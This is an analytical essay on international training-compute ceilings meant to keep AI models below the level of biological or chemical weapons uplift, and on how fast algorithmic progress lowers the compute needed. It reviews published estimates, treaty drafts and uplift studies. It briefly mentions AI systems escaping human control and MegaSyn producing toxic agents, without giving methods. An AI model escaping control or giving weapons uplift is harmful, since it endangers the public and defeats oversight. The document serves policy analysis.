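# Falling compute requirements for biological and chemical weapons uplift, and the case for ever-lower training ceilings

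## The argument that a weapons-related compute ceiling must keep falling

A training-compute ceiling is a proposed international rule that would forbid anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. One purpose of such a rule is to keep models below the level at which they would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Computation is convenient to limit because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find. But the computation needed to reach a given ability shrinks over time, as researchers find better algorithms and assemble better training data. A ceiling that prevents the training of a dangerous model today would allow an equally dangerous one some years later. The parties to the rule would therefore have to keep lowering the ceiling, perhaps until it reached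 ordinary hardware, meaning computers that individuals or small organisations own and that no inspection regime tracks.

Such a rule is meant to prevent uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to make a weapon when they have an AI system, compared with not having it. The comparison matters because some of the relevant protocols may already be public. According to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a model could add to them instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens, simpler versions of technical procedures, and advice on laboratory errors.

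### What training compute measures

A large language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen material, such as example answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question.

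Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

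Developers can estimate the training compute of a language model before they start, from the approximation

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from the work that each token causes. Making the prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At full rated speed that would occupy some 4,000 A100 chips for twelve weeks, and in practice longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

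The formula covers only pre-training, and people disagree about whether a legal limit should cover more. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone. When they wrote, fine-tuning, the most common kind of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it many times on the same model. The European Union's AI Act adds up all the training compute. The wider count looks safer for a ceiling. Heim and Koessler report that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and the 1% figure predates the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho, writing in 2026 for the research organisation Epoch AI, noted that post-training for reasoning had become a main focus of the leading developers, and that there is too little public data to work out how fast its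 compute use has grown.

Neither count includes inference, although a model can often give better answers when a user lets it compute for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a gap in current thresholds, because the extra computation can change a model's risk without changing its training compute.

Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly predictably, lower error tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

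### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Most compute thresholds in law are reporting thresholds, which impose duties such as notification or evaluation on developers who exceed them but leave training legal. The EU's AI Act requires developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

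A ceiling prohibits training above a set amount of compute. No ceiling is in force, but several drafts exist, and some combine the two instruments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which neither civilians nor militaries could develop or use a model, and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. The model in the worked example, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall just short of the European reporting threshold but would be nine times Miotti's ceiling.

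An outdated number does more harm in a ceiling than in a reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model's capabilities, because compute is a crude proxy. A regulator whose reporting threshold is too high misses some models it should have examined, but a treaty whose ceiling is too high permits models it was meant to prevent. Nobody has to test those models unless a lower reporting threshold also applies.

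### Absolute and relative targets

Whether a compute limit should move up or down depends on what it is meant to track. A relative target tracks the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as setting such a target, because it defines the models of concern as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time. When they wrote, training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a limit pegged to the frontier would rise from 10^25 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in two years.

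An absolute target is a fixed capability, so its limit depends on the compute requirement, which is the least training compute with which anyone can reach that capability at a given date. Software progress (better algorithms and data) divides the requirement by some factor every year. If *R* is the requirement today and *a* is the annual reduction factor, the requirement after *t* years is *R* / *a*^*t*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates of *a* ranging from 3 to 60. If *a* is 3, for example, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP falls to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. By then the two limits, which started out equal, are about 144 times apart.

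A ceiling against weapons uplift aims to keep models below a fixed level of capability. Growing a pathogen or synthesising a nerve agent does not get harder when the best models improve, so a model that gave dangerous help one year gives about the same help the next, however far it has fallen behind the frontier.

Heim and Koessler distinguish a model's capability from the risk it poses. If vaccines, screening or public-health institutions improve, a model with the same capability does less damage, so a compute threshold could fall more slowly than software progress would suggest, stay where it is, or even rise. They therefore treat the pace of software progress as the upper limit on how fast the threshold would need to fall. That seems slightly too strong. If laboratory equipment became cheaper or more people had bad intentions, a less capable model would be enough to cause the same harm,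 and the threshold would have to fall faster than software progress alone would require.

Efficiency gains are also a reason to raise thresholds. They let more small companies and academic groups train models of a given ability, so a limit that fell with the compute requirement would cover more and more of them. For a reporting threshold, that is a serious burden to weigh against the modest loss of oversight from raising it. A ceiling burdens small groups more, because it bans them from training these models rather than requiring them to report, but raising it to spare them would make the dangerous models legal again.

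### The argument in numbered premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is a target level: a biological or chemical capability that the ceiling is meant to keep models from reaching, and that takes some minimum of training compute to reach at present.
2. Software progress lowers that compute requirement year after year.
3. The fall applies to biological and chemical capability, and not only to the general abilities on which researchers usually measure it.
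4. The fall continues at small scale, so that it also benefits training runs well below today's largest.
5. A ceiling that is to keep models below the target level must therefore come down at least as fast as the requirement does.
6. At some point the ceiling reaches hardware that nobody can monitor, and nobody can enforce it.

There is little evidence about where the target level lies, though its existence seems the safest of these claims. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants worked on biological-threat tasks. Those given GPT-4 as well as the internet were at most mildly more accurate than those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The review also cites an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without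 a language model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its results are weak evidence about later models. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a later study in which language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts who took the same test. But the test was written, and good answers do not establish that a reader could carry out the work from beginning to end. The level also depends on the user. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the answers.

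The argument can hold despite much of this uncertainty. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a tenfold error in the estimate of today's requirement moves every later date by about two years, but the requirement still falls. The argument would be weaker if no model could reach the target through computation, for instance because what is missing is manual laboratory skill.

The argument also depends on software progress continuing under the ceiling, which would prevent researchers from running their largest experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had needed and concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

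The argument needs a separate premise for biology and chemistry because researchers have measured most of the compute savings on general language tasks, and the compute needed for specialised knowledge may not fall at the same pace. In some cases it may already be too low for any ceiling to matter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that thresholds are no practical restriction in some domains because training takes so little compute. It also describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When its users set it to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. The argument for a falling ceiling therefore applies mainly to general-purpose models.

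Some methods save a large share of the compute in a huge training run but very little in a small one. If most of the measured progress came from such methods, the compute requirement would fall quickly at first, then more and more slowly as it approached the amount that individuals can afford.

If all this is right, the ceiling has to fall as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. The drafters can start it well below the danger level, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, did in its 2025 draft agreement, but a margin only postpones the first reduction. Barnett argues that the parties can respond by lowering the ceiling for monitored data centres, but that this has no effect on small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, he thinks governing AI through compute would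 probably be infeasible.

### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made an early and prominent case for a falling compute ceiling in *Time* magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and the tracking of every graphics chip sold. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training and wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms", but he gave no starting figure or rate of reduction.

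He wanted the ceiling because he expected a superhuman AI to kill everyone, not because of weapons. He considered one exemption, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at the first complication. A ceiling meant to prevent biological weapons could hardly exempt those systems.

Proposals for international institutions soon included a falling ceiling. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a prohibition at about 10^24 FLOP for everyone else. They conceded that a compute-based threshold may become unviable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper, and proposed lowering it over time. Miotti's draft treaty followed a month later. Its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review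 the ceiling, and it includes a statement that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms, and even prompting techniques, improve. In the same year, Pilz, Heim and Brown analysed how rising efficiency spreads a given capability to more developers.

By 2025 this point had become routine. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records that the proposals provide for periodic revision of their thresholds to account for algorithmic progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list such progress among the core difficulties of verifying that states comply with an agreement of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance.

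Nearly all of this literature concerns catastrophic AI in general, meaning systems that escape human control or that speed up AI research until another system escapes. Biological weapons appear as one example among several. Miotti's introduction, for instance, cites testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that systems enabling biological weapons were likely within two to three years, but the treaty text defines dangerous AI without mentioning such weapons. The weapons version of the argument is usually a brief application of the general one. In a typical case, a long article for Epoch AI on software progress, Ho remarks that if many actors can easily copy each innovation, then shortly after the best models can help novices develop biological weapons, the novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. He adds that whether this holds depends on the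 numbers.

The remark needs correcting before it can support a policy. A novice in biology is likely to be a novice in machine learning too, and training a model takes expertise as well as compute. But the novice doesn't have to train the model, because one competent group anywhere could train it under an outdated ceiling and publish its parameters. Others could then copy the parameters and run the model on far fewer chips than the training took. The relevant compute requirement is therefore that of the most efficient developer willing to publish.

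The argument also changes in other ways when it is about weapons rather than catastrophe in general. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main violators would be well-resourced states, which have a lot to hide. For weapons, the violator may be a handful of people, so ordinary hardware becomes the critical limit much sooner. The ceiling may also have to start lower. Barnett's plan lets everyone keep running existing models because it assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous yet. If some existing model has already passed the target level for weapons, no ceiling on training can recall it. The parties would then have to monitor inference as well, down to the small clusters that can run such a model, and Barnett expects this may be prohibitively difficult.

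## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

Barnett's range for the annual reduction in the compute needed for a given capability runs from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The requirement would fall to a tenth of its starting value in a little over two years at the low end and in less than seven months at the high end. A treaty written for one of these rates would be badly wrong under the other. Some of the gap is statistical noise, and the rest arises because researchers have measured different things under the name of algorithmic progress.

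### Efficiency gains, catch-up and the frontier

When algorithms and data are held fixed, models trained with more compute are more capable. A better algorithm or data set reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, and the compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it falls. If a new method lets a run of 10^24 FLOP match what used to take 3 × 10^24, the gain is 3.

Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. It is the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result, so the new run in this example has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The picture assumes that the line keeps its slope when it moves, which would make the gain equal for small and large runs. That assumption may be false. Anson Ho, in his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, adds that the concept works less well when a developer uses distillation,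 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets the developer reproduce an existing capability with less compute, but it does not let the developer reach a higher capability than before with the same compute.

Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), therefore separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone can observe it by waiting for a model to reach a certain score and then recording the smaller training runs that later match it. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better software brings to the best models, for a given growth in compute. To measure it, researchers have to estimate something that never happened, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have performed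 with vastly more compute. They usually train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

Catching up may be faster than advancing the frontier, because a latecomer knows the goal is reachable, may know how the leader got there, and can often train on the leader's outputs.

Catch-up progress is the rate that matters for the ceiling, because the capability level needed for weapons uplift is fixed. Frontier progress affects when the first model reaches that level, which matters to the drafters only if no model has reached it yet.

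### Two ways of estimating the rate

The simpler method tracks how the least training compute needed to reach a fixed test score falls over time. The researcher picks a score and finds the first model with known training compute that reached it. The researcher keeps that model and each later one that reached the score with less compute than any before it, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. If the line falls by *s* powers of ten a year, the annual reduction factor is 10^*s*, so a fall of 1.2 gives a factor of about 16. The researcher repeats this for other scores and takes some average of the results.

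Scher checks the idea on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, one eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 47 in a year.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen depend heavily on the score used to define that capability. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image classification, explains why. Early models can reach an easy score by using more compute, so better software seems to have saved little. Early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so software seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. The choice of score alone can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

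*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once and so, in effect, average over all the possible scores. In its simplest form the model is

S = k × ln C + b

where S is a capability score, C is training compute, k is the amount of capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. Suppose b rises by Δb in a year. To keep S where it was, ln C must fall by Δb / k, so the annual reduction factor is

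a = e^(Δb / k)

A small *k* makes *a* large, because if extra compute does little for capability, better software must explain most of the observed improvement. Since *k* is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the answer a lot. Estimating *k* is hard because compute and software have improved together for years. The method also needs plenty of data and assumes an equation that is unlikely to be exactly right.

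### The published estimates

The earliest figures concern image classifiers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later statistical estimate that the requirement halves every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), which is a factor of 2.5 a year.

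*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for language models. It uses more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fits an equation in which parameters and training data both become more productive each year. The compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which most people round to 3. Ho's review gives a wider interval for this factor, 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

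This factor of 3 is the figure most people quote, but the data behind it stop in 2023, before reasoning models, and cover only pre-training. The study also measured how well models predict text, and a model can get much better at answering questions without getting much better at predicting text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured performance at tasks instead. Most benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. The team used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to that difficulty. The main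 analysis uses data from 2023 onward.

The team estimated k by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Members of a family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute, so software progress cannot distort the slope. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. The annual reduction factor is therefore e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. Estimates from the individual families vary. Two give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, which the team could not explain. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

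Other reasonable choices on the same data move the result as well:

- If the trend runs through the models with the best software, instead of the most capable ones, the factor is 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This version suits a ceiling better, because the compute requirement depends on the most efficient developer.
- Including distilled models gives about 5.
- Estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which trend is used. The team expects this to be too low, because part of the benefit of better software ends up in k.
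- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.
- Line-fitting gives anything from 2 to 400, with a median of 10. The team calls this check quite unreliable.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how the length of tasks AI can complete depends on compute and algorithms. Ho's review lists the paper's estimate as 3, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

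Scher used models from March 2023 to September 2025. He took their training compute from Epoch AI's database and their capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then fitted a line at every fifth point of the index. The median annual factor is 16. A weighted mean, which gives more weight to levels with more models on the line, is 57, which he rounds to 60. His final estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

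*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price users paid for a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The researchers then restricted the analysis to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps their prices closer to cost. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year. This figure measures savings in inference and cannot be applied to training, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for longer, which raises its training compute.

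Ho's own best guess, in the 2026 review, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute including post-training. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next. As a check, he compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho used OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how MMLU scores rise with compute, then worked out how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Spread over the years between the two models, the gain is a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

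| Estimate | Evidence | Method | Annual reduction factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 38 benchmarks, 2023 onward | Statistical model | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, check | Same data | Line-fitting | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, check | Same data | Regression | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
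| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Line-fitting | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
| Scher for MIRI, forecast | The above and earlier studies | Judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Prices of open-weight models | Price trend less hardware gains | 3 (inference) | 5 to 10 before deductions |
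| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Published estimates | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Few models, and uncertain compute

Each of Scher's lines is based on two to eight models. The steepest, at 45 points on the index, has six models, spans only seven months of 2025, and gives a factor of about 30,000. Without that line, and with his other weights unchanged, the mean falls from 57 to about 25. The median barely changes, which is a good reason to prefer it. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe an even more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

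Often nobody outside a company knows how much compute a model took. Line-fitting is especially sensitive to mistakes in these estimates because it selects the models that used the least compute. If someone underestimates a model's compute, the model ends up on the line, whereas a model with an overestimate is usually left out and the mistake goes unnoticed. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200 until he found wrong entries for a couple of models in the database.

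In the discussion under Scher's post, one critic argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used extra compute to compensate for inefficient methods. The critic said that catching up with such developers is easy and is little evidence of how easy it would be to catch up with an efficient one. When Scher reran the analysis without those models, the weighted mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but pointed out that the mean had still changed a lot after the removal of what amounted to one data point.

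They also discussed missing models such as OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Scher had no good compute figure for o1, but including it would have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply. Another commenter noticed that some of the index scores for older models were estimates. Scher replied that using only models from July 2024 onward gave similar results, with a median of about 17 and a weighted mean of about 70.

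By the end the two sides were close. The critic still thought the method overstated catch-up progress, but agreed that 3 was too low. Both forecasts started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which reached 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. The forecasts were for 29 September 2026, so anyone with reliable compute figures for the latest models can now check them.

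### Tests that flatter newer models

Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Both problems tend to grow as a benchmark ages, so a later model may match an earlier one's score without matching its ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They divided recent benchmarks into those on which leading developers had published their own results and those on which they had not, then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with developer-published results, which the team equates to two months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of training compute. A single doubling spread over several years would barely change an estimate that compute requirements fall by a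 factor of 6 a year. However, the comparison cannot detect a bias that inflates both groups equally, such as a general shift in training towards exam-like tasks.

### Post-training and the cost of running the model

As Ho warns in a review, no estimate fully captures progress in post-training, and the omission can make the estimated factor too high or too low. Studies of pre-training alone leave out the large gains from better post-training, which Ho puts at roughly tenfold for early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Studies like Scher's include those gains in the scores but leave out most of the post-training compute, which makes recent models seem to have needed less compute than they did. Scher believes the missing compute is below 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models in his study, though not for Grok 4.

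Reasoning models also shift some of the cost from the developer to the user. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and the older one 8.5 million. Scher estimates that this cost roughly $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. His critic saw this as a reason to lower the estimated rate of decline, since training compute no longer reflects the full cost of getting an answer.

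Scher's argument is stronger if the ceiling is meant to prevent misuse. Someone trying to make a weapon can afford tens or even thousands of dollars, so the existence of a model able to help matters more than the cost of using it. The critic replied that costs add up on tasks at the edge of what models can do. That may be true, but a treaty that limits only training compute would not stop a user from paying those costs.

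### Similar numbers for different things

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, is more sceptical. It argues that three seemingly consistent estimates of progress measure different things and agree only by coincidence. On its account, the eight-month halving time of Ho and colleagues (2024) partly reflects old inventions that help more in larger training runs. The guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about a factor of 4 a year probably includes engineering that keeps chips busy, and the factor of 3 a year in *The Price of Progress* comes mostly from distillation into small models.

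The point about Amodei matters for a ceiling because a limit counted in FLOP isn't affected by how efficiently a company uses its chips. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their rated speed that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company saves time and money and might count this as a 1.5-fold gain, but the training run still contains exactly as many operations.

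The essay's test case is nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less after seven years. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. Only the algorithms and the data would reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year, which is well below most of the other estimates. This breakdown is a guess about one very small model, so it can't settle how fast compute requirements fall, but it shows how much of a fall in cost can come from changes that don't reduce the compute needed.

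The essay does not count reinforcement learning and other post-training methods as efficiency gains. A commenter objected that it should, because a smaller model with such training can match a larger one without it. The commenter is right for the purpose of setting a ceiling, because whoever drafts it needs to know how little compute is enough to reach a given capability, whatever the source of the savings.

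### Differences between laboratories

The most serious statistical objection comes from Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. This is untrue, and it matters because laboratories take the quality of their methods into account when deciding how much data and compute to use.

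Whitfill works through the data side of the equation, leaving the number of parameters aside:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − γ × (year)

Here L is prediction error, D is the amount of training data, β is the benefit of more data, and γ is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data. The rate of progress is γ / β. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate. If they use less data because they can outperform others without it, the regression underestimates β and overestimates the rate. Both patterns are plausible. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the size of these errors depends on his assumptions.

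Experiments that vary data while holding the methods fixed avoid this problem, and they put β at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means that their rate of decline in required compute is about nine times too high. Dividing the exponential rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years, and the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.1 each year.

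With a factor of 1.1, a training ceiling would hardly need to fall for years. But Whitfill calls the ninefold figure very much a first pass, and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Ho calls the objection potentially quite devastating for his 2024 paper.

This objection has less force against the later work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the effect of compute within single families of models, where methods are the same by design, and still arrives at 6. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 holds compute roughly constant, so most of the difference must come from software. Line-fitting has a similar problem, because a difference in how efficiently two laboratories use compute can look like progress over time, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Whitfill proposes solving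 the problem with experiments in which researchers assign algorithms or compute at random.

### What a treaty drafter could defend

Several papers since mid-2026 have reused these estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the *Rosetta Stone* paper's estimate of 6. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 runs from the 2024 estimate to Scher's weighted mean. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, pools older measurements for its baseline, including the 2024 estimate and the nine-month figure for images. It gives priority to long series of direct compute measurements, which is reasonable for a long-run average but gives little weight to the years since reasoning models appeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions the standard equation because progress so far has mostly benefited large training runs.

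A range of 3 to 20, with 10 as the planning figure, seems defensible for general capability. The evidence for 3 comes mainly from pre-training before 2024, and studies that include later models and some post-training gains mostly give higher figures. Lower values are possible, and most of the published intervals include 2, but planning on 2 assumes that Whitfill's correction is large and applies to recent models. The upper end of 20 matches Scher's forecast, the regression of Ho, Denain and colleagues, and their result for the Llama 3.1 family. The case for 60 depends too much on one line fitted to six models.

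Three results lie near 10: Ho's best guess, the median from line-fitting in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and the 9 for models with the best software. These results are not independent, because Ho contributed to all three and they use much the same compute estimates as Scher's work. An error in those estimates would affect nearly everything in the upper half of the range.

A drafter could also argue for using the high end of this range, since an outdated ceiling permits dangerous models. But any error compounds each year. After three years, the compute requirement would be 27 times lower if it fell by a factor of 3 a year, 1,000 times lower at a factor of 10, and 8,000 times lower at a factor of 20. The range can therefore guide a ceiling for a year or two but is too wide to set one much further ahead.

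## Whether the savings reach small training runs

The evidence that compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 to 20 a year comes mostly from large training runs. Even Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the more efficient models in Scher's data, took some 4,000 times as much compute as a single A100 chip can provide in a week. Estimating when ordinary hardware will be enough to train a dangerous model therefore requires extending the trend to much smaller runs, which works only if better software helps small runs as much as large ones.

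### Parallel shifts and changes of slope

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, each way of building models appears as a rising line. A method that halves the compute needed at every scale shifts the line left without changing its slope. A method that saves a larger share of compute on larger runs, which researchers call a scale-dependent innovation, makes the line steeper.

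Most published estimates assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls at the same rate for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because they had too little data to test it. They warned that the compute requirement might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

Experimenters usually measure prediction error instead of capability, and they describe each way of building models with an equation of the form

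L = E + A / C^α

where L is the error, C is training compute, E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants for that way of building models. An innovation that changes only A produces a parallel shift. An innovation that raises α makes the line steeper, and its gain then grows in proportion to

C^(α_new / α_old − 1)

where C is the compute of the run that uses the new method.

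### The Transformer's growing advantage

The main evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a tiny modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the effects were small. A newer activation function (the step that lets a network represent more than straight-line relationships) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. The gains also overlapped, so undoing four improvements together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying their separate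 effects predicted 3.43. Even with generous allowances for inventions they had not tested, the team could explain less than a factor of 100.

The team then tested how the gains change with scale by training LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, in runs from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, processes a text in order and carries a running summary forward. Its successor, the Transformer, can draw directly on every earlier token. A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP matched an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. The fitted values of α were 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Removing the Transformer's later improvements gave an α of 0.089, so those improvements had barely changed α.

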